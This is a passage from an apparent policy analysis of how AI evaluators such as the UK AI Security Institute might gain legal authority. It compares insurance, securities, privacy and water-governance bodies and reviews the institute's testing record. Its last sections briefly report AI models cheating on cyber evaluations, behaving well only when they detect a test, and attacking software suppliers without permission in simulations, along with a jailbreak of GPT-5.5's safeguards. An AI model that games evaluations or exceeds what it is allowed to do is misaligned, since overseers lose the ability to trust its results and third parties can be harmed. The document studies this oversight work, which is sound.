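Defenders reply that the NAIC's members are public officials, and that the manual settles technical questions and leaves broad policy to the legislature. Uniform accounts also save money, since an insurer that operates nationwide can keep one set of books. Finally, a state can always depart from the manual, because its commissioner can allow a different accounting treatment and its legislature can repeal the reference altogether. This last reply is legally correct but less convincing in practice, because the accreditation programme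 discourages general departures. Schwarcz's objection would be stronger still if an American state incorporated the UK AISI's future documents, since officials who answer to a British minister would then be changing the state's law.

The NAIC also issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, which says that insurers are "expected to develop, implement, and maintain a written program" for responsible use of AI (NAIC 2023). The bulletin interprets existing state laws, including those on unfair trade practices and insurance rates, and is not a model law. It also describes the documents that regulators may ask for. Maryland's commissioner, Kathleen Birrane, called it an "interpretive bulletin" for each state to consider (InsuranceNewsNet, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*).

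By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the NAIC Model Bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance, and the other 22 states had neither. Twenty-one of the adoptions came in 2024, four in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found little sign of enforcement as of spring 2025.

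The contrast with accreditation suggests that usefulness alone is not enough to get a document adopted. The same body persuaded every state to pass its solvency laws, which states are penalized for refusing, but only about half to issue a bulletin they could refuse without penalty. But some states may have thought the bulletin unnecessary because it restates laws they already had.

The bulletin also shows how a technical document can enter regulation indirectly. An insurer's programme "may adopt, incorporate, or rely upon" a framework from an official standards organisation, such as Version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISSI belongs to NIST, but the framework is a general guide to managing risk and does not contain CAISSI's tests. Because the bulletin cites a fixed edition, a revised framework would not automatically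 replace it.

### Openings in AI law

Several AI laws and codes leave room for an outside body's standards or tests. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as an emerging de facto national standard for transparency. The main addition in Illinois is a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In September 2026, California passed another law, SB 813, on AI auditors (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In Europe, developers can use the European Commission's *Code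 of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Provision | Operative words | Legal effect | Does it name the UK AISI or CAISSI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, on standards | "Incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | The developer must describe how it approaches this | No |
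| California SB 53, on federal rules | "laws, regulations, or guidance documents" | The state may let developers follow a federal document on incident reporting instead of its own rule | No, though CAISSI could write such a document |
| Illinois SB 315, on federal rules | Similar to California's | The state must recognise equivalent federal rules, which have to cover risk mitigation and audits too | No |
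| California SB 813 | "relevant to, but not conclusive of" | A court may consider an audit when someone sues over harm | No |
| EU code, on testing | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Companies that sign the code must arrange outside tests, with some exceptions | No |
| EU code, on identifying risks | "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes" | Companies must take into account information from bodies that the EU AI Office endorses | Only through the network they belong to |

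SB 53's provision on standards is weak because a developer only has to describe its approach to them, and could presumably say that no existing standard suits its models. But the law also requires the developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework to give the UK AISI every new model before release, breaking that promise would violate California law and carry a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer can therefore make working with an evaluator its own legal duty. It can also remove that duty, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

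Lawyers are already advising companies on which standards to choose. National Law Review recommends aligning the framework with NIST AI 600-1, a guide to the risks of generative AI, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Neither limits what a model may be able to do. But a company can cite them in a legal document more easily than an evaluator's report on one model, because they are recognisable standards with a number and a publisher.

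The provisions on federal rules come closest to incorporation. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on reporting safety incidents if the document is at least as strict as the state's own rule. A developer that opts to follow the document breaks state law if it fails to comply, even though the guidance was not binding when the federal agency wrote it. CAISI could write such guidance, but the UK AISI could not, because the document has to be federal. In Illinois the guidance would have to include independent audits, so CAISI's tests alone would not qualify.

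The Illinois audit does less for AI evaluators than one might expect, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the model is dangerous. According to The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), the auditor must work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards, which in the United States are written mainly for accountants. The accounting profession has thus gained a place in the law that AI evaluators have not. According to the same article, the specialised testing laboratories don't usually certify compliance, and many have ties to the companies they would examine.

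The EU code asks more of developers. A company that signs it must normally get independent outsiders to test a high-risk model, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, have good information security, and not depend financially on the company. The company should give them enough time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It must also describe to the AI Office how the evaluators' input affected its decision to go ahead.

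But the company chooses the evaluators and defines the level of risk it considers acceptable. Even if an outside tester reports a serious danger, the code may not treat the report as a failed test. In Raz's terms, the code guarantees that evaluators will be heard as advisers but leaves practical authority with the developer. The code is voluntary, as CSET notes, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act.

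The Act behind it does bind developers, and the AI Office can now enforce it. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Whoever writes the protocols that regulators accept as the state of the art will influence what the law requires, even if the Act does not name them. The duty changes as the state of the art does, rather as it would under dynamic incorporation. But the AI Office and the courts would still have to decide which protocols count, so an evaluator could not change the duty just by publishing a new edition.

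The code does name one outside document on security, a report by the think tank RAND on how to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The code cites it only as an example of relevant guidance. The report was public and described levels of protection that a company could compare with its own. RAND had no official role, but its report got into the code and the government institutes' tests did not.

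SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors. The agency must consider existing standards from government agencies, auditors and others, and the law doesn't limit these to American ones, so a British test method could shape the criteria. Audits remain voluntary, and a developer is not liable solely for failing to meet a standard, but a developer accused of carelessness could cite a good audit in court. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit.

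Contracts could give evaluators' tests force without legislation. The NAIC bulletin suggests that insurers who buy AI systems include terms entitling them to reports from "qualified auditing entities", but it doesn't name any. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that governments require audits in their purchasing and buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer or procurement office could then insist on a particular evaluator's test, but for now these are mostly proposals.

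### What an evaluator's documents would need

On paper, the provisions on federal rules offer CAISI the most direct route to the fourth step. The route has some political support. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has worked on a bill to make the center permanent, called its evaluations essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In practice the center is badly placed to use this route, because a state cannot designate unpublished guidance. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described it as no longer publishing its research.

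The EU's AI Act is probably the UK AISI's best opportunity. The Act already requires developers to test, a regulator can enforce that duty, and the phrase "state of the art" applies regardless of the tester's nationality. European officials might prefer to copy a British method into their own standard, but that would still be enough to reach the fourth step.

Either institute would need to publish its method separately from its reports on individual models, with a version number and a date, and keep old versions available. A report on one model, released soon after the model, is useful to the developer and the public, but a legislator cannot turn it into a rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions change. A developer could then tell whether last month's result still covers a model it has since updated.

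Someone would also have to approve new versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body that would oversee auditors and set standards, subject to final government approval. The body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes rules for American auditors that the SEC must approve. This would answer most of Schwarcz's objection, because a public authority would approve every change, but each approval would take time.

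A pass mark is harder to supply. Under the 1988 Basel rule, a bank could calculate whether it held the required 8% capital, and a food inspector can compare a residue with a Codex limit. A description of a model's weaknesses does not give a court a limit to apply. But expertise in testing does not qualify an evaluator to choose that limit alone. Under the Codex, scientists assess the risk and governments vote on the standard. A law on AI could similarly name an evaluator's method and set the limit itself. The hormone dispute suggests that legislators' votes on the limit would be about trade as well as safety.

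Publishing AI tests creates a problem that publishing food standards does not, because a public set of hacking or bioweapon tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But people need to be able to read the law that binds them, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the release of toy-safety standards for that reason. An evaluator could publish the procedure, including what the test measures, how many attempts the model gets and how attempts are scored, and keep the tasks secret, as examination boards do. Two laboratories would also have to reach roughly the same result on the same model, or developers would choose the more lenient one.

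Legal status might also encourage companies to do only the minimum, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the state's auditor laws, sees a danger in voluntary testing too, because companies may do it for show.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present system, in which AI companies pay their evaluators, with credit rating before the 2008 crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Credit rating is also an example of incorporation, because American regulators had been writing ratings into their rules since the 1930s. Many sellers therefore needed a rating whether or not investors trusted it, and the rating agencies kept their business even when their judgments were poor. In 2010 Congress ordered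 federal agencies to remove the references to ratings from their rules.

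## Does informal authority lead to legal powers, or take their place?

In 2011, a year after Congress ordered credit ratings removed from American rules, the EU put the rating agencies under a new supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which could inspect and fine them. ESMA replaced a committee of national regulators that could only make recommendations.

Some informal bodies gain legal powers. People may come to depend on a body, find that it cannot settle a dispute or act in an emergency, and ask a legislature to fix that. But a body that works reasonably well may instead remove the pressure to legislate. If every AI developer willingly handed its models to a public tester, a minister would struggle to explain why Parliament should spend a year passing a law to make them do it.

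### How informal rules get into treaties

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Adrienne Héritier developed a theory of this in *Formal and Informal Institutions under Codecision* (2002), a study of the procedure by which the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers pass EU laws together. The Maastricht Treaty introduced the procedure in 1993 but left much of the relationship between the two bodies unclear. If they failed to agree, the Council could bring back its own version, which became law unless an absolute majority of Parliament rejected it.

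The Council used this right only once, in 1994, for a directive on telephone services. A compromise would have been easy to reach, but Parliament voted the directive down to show that the right was worthless. When governments negotiated the Amsterdam Treaty a few years later, Parliament could argue that abolishing the right would change nothing in practice, and the governments abolished it.

The same treaty also built on an informal practice: negotiators from both sides had begun to meet privately in small groups, known as trialogues. The Council had too few staff to take a growing number of disputes through the formal conciliation committee, which had dealt with 66 of the first 165 laws. The Council's secretariat therefore proposed letting the two sides finish a law at the first reading, which was possible only because of the trialogues. Between August 2000 and July 2001, they finished 19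 of 66 laws that way.

Parliament did well in this bargaining although the treaty had given it the weaker position. Its members faced less pressure from voters over a failed law than national governments did. They could also wait, while each country chairing the Council had six months to show results.

In *Codecision and Institutional Change*, Farrell and Héritier (2007) predict that member states will write an informal rule into the next treaty if they all like it, abolish it if they all dislike it, and leave it informal if they disagree. An actor that can veto something else governments want can sometimes force them to formalise a rule, unless they all oppose it. Moury (2007) found something similar in the appointment of the Commission, where Parliament gained informal influence by threatening delay, and the treaty could later confirm that influence even though some governments had objected.

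Informal change can also make formal change less likely. The Commission has an almost exclusive right to propose EU laws, and Rasmussen (2007), in *Challenging the Commission's right of initiative*, asks why governments never rewrote that rule even though practice had moved away from it. The informal changes already gave Parliament and the member states enough of what they wanted, so they saw little reason to take on the effort and risk of a treaty change.

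Powerful members may also prefer informality because it leaves them in control. Rodriguez Toribio found that the strongest countries in the FATF formalised technical matters, such as the scope of its rules and how it monitors countries, but kept enforcement, membership and decision-making much looser. The FATF still has no treaty.

This theory is not very encouraging for AI evaluators. The European Parliament could bargain because it already had the legal power to block laws, and the EU revised its treaties every few years, which gave Parliament repeated chances to have its practices written into law. An evaluator can withhold only its tests, and a developer that finds testing inconvenient might not mind. The evaluator's practices would probably become law only if someone with a veto pushed for it.

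### The securities regulators' committee

The European Commission set up the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) in June 2001. It brought together the national authorities that supervise stock markets and investment firms. It advised the Commission and encouraged its members to apply EU rules in the same way, but could not force them to. It had about 20 staff, funded by voluntary contributions from its members.

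CESR gained authority mainly through its standards. In *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) tracked the adoption of three standards and a set of guidelines in 29 countries. Britain, Ireland and Italy turned all four documents into binding national rules. Germany and France were more selective, and Austria and Iceland adopted only the guidelines, which were the least demanding. In CESR's own survey, 75% of national regulators rated its influence on their rules as quite high or very high, and none rated it low. On the five-step scale, CESR had reached the fourth step in many countries while still having no powers of its own.

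Adoption was slow, however. Regulators who sat on many of CESR's working groups tended to adopt a key accounting standard by 2006, and most of the others had adopted it by 2010. That pace may suit accounting rules, but it is too slow for a financial panic.

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the Commission asked a group chaired by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, how to repair European financial supervision. The de Larosière Group reported in February 2009 that CESR and its sister committees for banking and insurance had been unable to agree on and carry out common decisions on short-selling (betting that a share price will fall) or money-market funds. It said the basic reason was that the committees lacked legal powers. It added that their peer reviews had been ineffective and that they had too few staff to do many. The committees told the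 group that their advisory status would severely limit any further work.

A month before the de Larosière report, the European Commission tried a milder remedy. Its *Commission Decision* (2009) gave CESR a clearer list of tasks and let it decide by qualified majority when its members could not reach consensus, but stated that CESR "does not have any regulatory powers at Community level". The report soon made this compromise look inadequate.

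The Commission opened a consultation in March 2009, and the three committees answered together a month later in their *3L3 Joint Contribution to the European Commission's consultation* (2009). The Commission published its proposals that September. Parliament and the Council passed the law in 2010, and ESMA replaced CESR on 1 January 2011, keeping much of CESR's internal structure.

The European Parliament's *European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)*, an official summary of the law, lists ESMA's powers. ESMA can settle disputes between national regulators with binding decisions, investigate regulators that break EU law, and temporarily ban activities that threaten market stability. In some circumstances, it can also give orders directly to financial companies. But national regulators kept the day-to-day supervision of most firms.

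Why this happened is disputed. Maggetti and Gilardi point out that CESR's job was to regulate how markets and firms behave, not to prevent risks to the whole financial system. They suggest that the crisis created an opportunity to expand EU authority, and that ESMA may have been more a result of this than an admission that regulation had failed.

For *How to tame the beast*, Maggetti and Vagionaki (2022) interviewed nine insiders, several of whom said ESMA would not have appeared in 2011 without the crisis. But they also found that EU institutions and some governments had become suspicious of CESR, seeing it as a club of regulators with its own agenda. ESMA's budget goes through the Commission, and its chair appears before Parliament. On this account, legislators gave the regulators' network legal powers partly to bring it under control.

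Maggetti and Vagionaki's comparison case is the European Competition Network, which has linked national antitrust authorities since 2003. It began with a similar structure but never became an agency. They think this is because it remained under the Commission's control. But a study of two networks and nine interviews cannot rule out simpler explanations. The competition network had no crisis like that of 2008, and the Commission could already enforce competition law itself.

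ESMA's powers are still in dispute. In October 2026 EU finance ministers agreed that it should directly supervise only the most significant cross-border trading venues and the largest companies that settle trades, a compromise the Commission criticized, according to Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026). Parliament's draft position from June would have ESMA supervise all the EU's clearing houses and all 32 securities depositories, according to Mondaq's *Examining The June 2026 Rapporteur Reports On MISP* (2026).

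### The data protection working party

Article 29 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive created a group of national privacy regulators, usually called the Article 29 Working Party. It had a legal basis from the start, but only as an adviser. National regulators enforced the law in their own countries, and the working party published opinions on what the law meant.

Companies and courts paid attention to those opinions because the people who wrote them also enforced the law at home. In 2007 the working party questioned how long Google kept records of people's searches, and Google set a limit of 18 months. In an April 2008 opinion, the working party recommended a limit of no more than six months, and that September Google cut its limit to nine.

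A dispute that began in 2012 showed the limits of this influence. Google was combining its privacy policies so that it could merge each person's data from different services. The working party asked it to wait while regulators examined the change, and Google refused. The regulators then had to act country by country. The French authority imposed its maximum fine of €150,000 in January 2014, when Google's yearly revenue was around $60 billion.

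Several factors, rather than a single crisis, led to the reform. The Commission proposed a new law in January 2012, mainly because companies faced a different version of the 1995 rules in every country. It estimated that one set of rules would save businesses €2.3 billion a year. The Lisbon Treaty had also given the EU a clearer legal basis for legislating on privacy. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 then strengthened the law's supporters in Parliament.

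The working party had put forward its own ideas in December 2009, more than two years before the Commission's proposal. The Commission's draft replaced the working party with a European Data Protection Board that could give opinions, but kept the strongest powers to intervene for the Commission. Parliament and the Council rejected this and gave the Board the power to decide disputes. They adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and the Board began work when the regulation took effect in May 2018.

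Under the regulation, a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its European headquarters, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. Other regulators can object to its draft decisions. If the regulators cannot agree, the Board makes a binding decision. In 2023 the Irish regulator planned to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, without fining it. The Board required a fine, and Ireland imposed one of €1.2 billion.

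The Board still cannot fine a company itself. Its members are largely the same national regulators who sat on the working party, and on its first day it endorsed 16 of the working party's guidelines on the new law. So a decade of informal cooperation influenced the new body, although it does not explain why legislators wanted one.

### The Murray-Darling Basin Commission

The Murray and Darling rivers and their tributaries drain about a seventh of Australia, including parts of four states. Under the constitution, the states make most decisions about water, so farmers upstream can take water that towns and wetlands downstream need.

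The Murray-Darling Basin Commission began work in 1988 under an agreement between the federal government and the states. Parliaments later passed matching laws to approve a revised agreement, which gave the Commission firmer legal standing than the other bodies here. It managed the River Murray's dams and worked out each state's share of the water, but it could not limit how much water a state let its farmers use. It was neither a government department nor an agency of any one government, and it answered to a council of ministers whose decisions had to be unanimous.

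Its main achievement was a cap on water use. A 1995 audit found that the amount people took from the rivers had grown by 8% in six years, and could grow by another 14.5% under existing licences. The ministers agreed that each state should take no more than it would have taken with the dams, farms and rules of 1993–94. Computer models adjusted the figure for the weather, so a state's limit fell in a dry year. Independent auditors checked and published the results every year.

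The cap stopped most of the growth in river water use, especially in the southern states. But Queensland took years to settle its limits, and New South Wales exceeded its own in some valleys. A state that broke the cap had to explain the breach to the other ministers and say what it would do about it. The cap did not cover groundwater, whose use kept rising, and it returned no water to the rivers.

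A severe drought ended this arrangement. In January 2007, after the lowest flows into the Murray on record, Prime Minister John Howard offered A$10 billion for water reform and asked the states to hand over their powers. Victoria refused. The federal parliament passed the Water Act 2007 anyway, relying partly on its constitutional power to carry out international treaties, including one on wetlands. In 2008 the states, including Victoria, agreed to transfer limited powers, and the new Murray-Darling Basin Authority took over the Commission's work that December.

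The Authority drafts a plan that sets legal limits on water use, and the federal minister adopts it. The plan did not become law until November 2012, and its limits did not apply until July 2019. In 2017, a television investigation alleged that irrigators in New South Wales were taking water illegally while officials did little about it. Binding limits still depended on inspectors checking how much water was taken, and the federal government later moved enforcement to a separate inspector-general.

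### The Council of Australian Governments

The states and the federal government signed their 2008 deal on the rivers at a meeting of the Council of Australian Governments (COAG), which had no legal powers and never gained any. The prime minister, state premiers, territory leaders and the head of the local government association had been meeting under that name since 1992. When it began, neither the constitution nor any statute mentioned it, and courts generally could not enforce its agreements.

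COAG still steered national policy for almost three decades. In 1995 the leaders agreed to open state monopolies to competition and review roughly 1,800 laws that restricted it. The federal government paid the states more than A$5 billion to carry this out and withheld some of the money from states that fell behind. COAG had reached the third step of the scale, but it relied on federal money to make ignoring it costly.

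COAG had little need for powers of its own, because each leader could usually get a law through a parliament at home. Giving it powers would also have been very hard. The federal parliament could not simply let it command the states, and changing the constitution requires a referendum. By 2020, Australian voters had approved only 8 of the 44 changes put to them.

In March 2020, in response to the pandemic, the leaders began meeting as a "National Cabinet", often several times a week and by video. In May the prime minister, Scott Morrison, announced that it would replace COAG, whose procedures he considered slow and bureaucratic. National Cabinet has no legal powers either. The government claimed that it was a committee of the federal cabinet, which would have kept its papers secret, but a judge sitting on a federal tribunal rejected that claim in 2021.

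### Comparing the cases

| Body | Years until formalisation | Trigger | Powers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of European Securities Regulators, 2001 | Nearly 10 | The 2008 financial crisis | ESMA can bind national regulators, temporarily ban activities and supervise rating agencies |
| Article 29 Working Party, 1996 | 22 | No single event: uneven national laws, weak enforcement, surveillance disclosures | The European Data Protection Board can settle disputes between regulators |
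| Murray-Darling Basin Commission, 1988 | Nearly 21 | Drought | The Authority drafts binding limits on water use, and the minister adopts them |
| Council of Australian Governments, 1992 | Never, in 28 years | The pandemic led to another informal body | None |
| European Competition Network, 2003 | Not formalised | No comparable crisis | None of its own, though a 2018 directive strengthened its members |

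The European Council took longer than any of these bodies, 35 years from the Paris summit to full status as an institution.

Such a table makes formalisation look more common than it is. Scholars write about ESMA because it exists and publishes annual reports, while a committee that stopped meeting after four years leaves little to study. This selection can also exaggerate the importance of a crisis. If 10 of 100 informal bodies gained legal powers, 8 of them after a crisis, anyone who studied only those 10 would think that a crisis usually leads to powers. But if 40 of the other 90 had also been through a crisis, only 8 of the 48 bodies that had one, or 17%, gained powers. That is more than the 4% of bodies without a crisis, but still a small minority.

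### What legislators needed

With that caution, some conditions do recur. One is a visible failure that people blame on the lack of legal power. The de Larosière Group criticised Europe's supervisors, but it blamed the committees' paralysis on their lack of powers. Howard similarly blamed the rivers' problems on an arrangement that let any state block a decision. Morrison, by contrast, blamed COAG's procedures, so his solution was a faster meeting. The data protection case fits less well, because the failure built up slowly and the wish for uniform rules mattered at least as much.

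A legislature also has to be able to grant the legal powers. The EU's Parliament and Council could pass a regulation that bound every member state, and Australia's parliament found enough constitutional power to go ahead without Victoria. No legislature could do the same for COAG. National AI evaluators have an easier path because a single legislature can act, and there are already proposals in the UK and the US to establish them in statute. An international forum of evaluators would be closer to COAG, since each country would have to legislate separately or ratify a treaty.

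Someone must also have a draft ready while the failure is still in the news. The securities committees had evidence and proposals for de Larosière and the European Commission within months of the crash, and the privacy regulators had theirs before the Commission asked Parliament for a law. The coordination body doesn't have to write the draft, though. Howard's government wrote the water plan, which reduced the Murray-Darling Basin Commission's say over its own future.

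That is a risk for any body that hopes to gain powers. In all three successful cases, legislators created a successor and decided who would control it. National regulators kept their votes at ESMA and on the Data Protection Board, but the state governments lost much of their control over the rivers to a board that the federal government appoints. An AI institute that campaigned for a statute might find that Parliament gave the powers to an existing regulator and left the institute to do its laboratory work.

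An AI evaluator can influence how people explain a failure by putting its warnings in writing. Suppose a model it tested helps someone carry out a serious attack. If the developer released the model despite the evaluator's written warning, legislators would have a good reason to let evaluators block releases. If the evaluator found nothing, or warned the developer only by telephone, legislators could reasonably decide that the testing failed and spend the money elsewhere.

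## Do developers keep opening their models to an evaluator that cannot compel them? The UK record

No statute lets the UK AISI demand a model or delay a release, but developers have been giving it models to test before release since early 2024. How they behaved when giving access was inconvenient, and what they did with the findings, is some of the best evidence on whether an evaluator can gain authority without legal power.

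### What the institute is and what it receives

Ministers decide what the institute works on. The UK government's founding announcement of November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised tests for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the institute its present name and said it would concentrate on security and crime, not bias or freedom of speech, according to the science and technology department (DSIT) press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

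Britain has no general system for approving AI before release. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says that most British regulators check after release whether a product complied with the law. The institute's voluntary work with developers covers the period before release.

In May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to the New York Times. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold the shares after joining.

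Figures for the institute's money vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. The institute reports £66 million a year. The New York Times gives £360 million, which must be its total backing, since it would last about five and a half years at that rate. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about £60 million, close to the institute's own figure. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million, but that also has to pay for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The same press release mentions £200 million from the last Spending Review. This may be the source of the £66 million a year, since it would cover almost exactly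 three years.

The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It runs some tests with the safeguards switched off to find out what a model can do. On 8 July 2026, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that the institute had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (*Oral evidence*, 2026). As far as he knew, Britain was the only country besides the United States with such access before release. He called the access "very tenuous" and said that Britain owed it to "capability, not statute".

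That answer did not cover xAI or Meta. In January an MP had asked whether xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the same access that Google gave for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, and he gave the same reply in March to a question about xAI's Grok, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore know about cooperation mainly from what ministers and companies choose to announce.

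### From Mythos to Mythos 5.1

The institute's best-known evaluation is of Anthropic's Mythos, in April 2026. No other government body outside the United States could test the model, and the institute published its evaluation within six days. The main test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that evaluators attack for practice. The attack had 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But the simulated network was small and weakly defended, so the result is weak evidence of how Mythos would do against a well-protected company.

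Anthropic had already restricted Mythos when the institute published its evaluation, so the evaluation did not cause that decision. A company that calls its own model too dangerous to release may also be advertising it, but the evaluation gave outsiders an independent reason to believe the claim. By 16 April the government had sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, cites the institute's findings as background.

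Access became less dependable after that. On 12 June the US banned foreign access to Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban lasted less than three weeks and applied even to foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The British testers had seen both models before release, but in July the MP Charlie Maynard told Narayan that the testers had only interim results from a compressed testing period.

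Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the British institute test it beforehand, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, the Financial Times reported. According to Mint, a senior American official called the White House's request to review new models first "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time, so either the policy was looser than the official suggested or the companies had some choice.

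Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" still let the institute test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". His claim was narrower than Narayan's in July, because it could be true even if the institute had not seen some important models.

Washington dropped its request in October after Narayan lobbied for the change (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan was very confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". OpenAI later gave the institute an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and released the model in November.

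Anthropic seems to have faced few consequences for withholding Mythos 5.1. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it with the prime minister in the Commons, and critics on social media argued that the institute had no real power, but the government did not criticise the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still collaborating closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Ministers have a strong reason not to criticise a company whose goodwill they need to see its next model.

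### What developers do with the findings

Ministers say developers act on the institute's warnings. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many vulnerabilities before release, according to Parallel Parliament. This is a general claim from the government that funds the institute, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

Developers credit the institute in the safety cards they publish with new models to describe their testing. Narayan pointed to these cards when Maynard questioned how thorough the tests were. Maynard's example was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, apparently the chatbot whose safeguards the institute's team had broken through in about six hours. OpenAI tried to fix the weakness, but the institute could not verify that the final version of the safeguards worked.

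| Model | What the institute found | What is known of the developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos (Anthropic) | Finished a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Anthropic had already restricted access |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Finished a full simulated attack, the second model to do so | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models, in simulations | OpenAI had released the model before the institute published this |
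| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run | OpenAI released it with stricter safeguards against cyber misuse |

The last result came from Zero Energy, the hardest range the institute had built. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, and its builders planted no weaknesses in it. The models had to gain administrator control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

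The institute had planned to use the range for several months, but a model beat it in five hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That was presumably one of the fastest runs.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models skip the stage of breaking in from outside. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on public sale for about two weeks when the institute published its results. OpenAI says it requires extra security checks for wider access to the model's cyber abilities, but it is unclear whether the institute's results influenced this requirement.

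There seems to be no public example of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of the institute. When Maynard said in July that Britain could not stop the release of dangerous models, Narayan agreed: "We cannot stop those models".

The fixes are also weak evidence of authority, because a developer can run the testers' prompts and see the flaw for itself. Clearer evidence would be a company holding back a model because the institute judged it dangerous, even though the company's own tests had found it acceptable.

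### What the institute cannot see and will not tell

The institute does not receive information on how developers train their models, according to the New York Times. This matters more as models learn to recognise tests, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may pass, and testers who cannot see its training have fewer ways to find out. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber abilities.

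The AI Security Institute also keeps much of its work private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. It says the work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and research aims. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for making a pathogen, but a weaker one for refusing to say which companies let the institute test their models.

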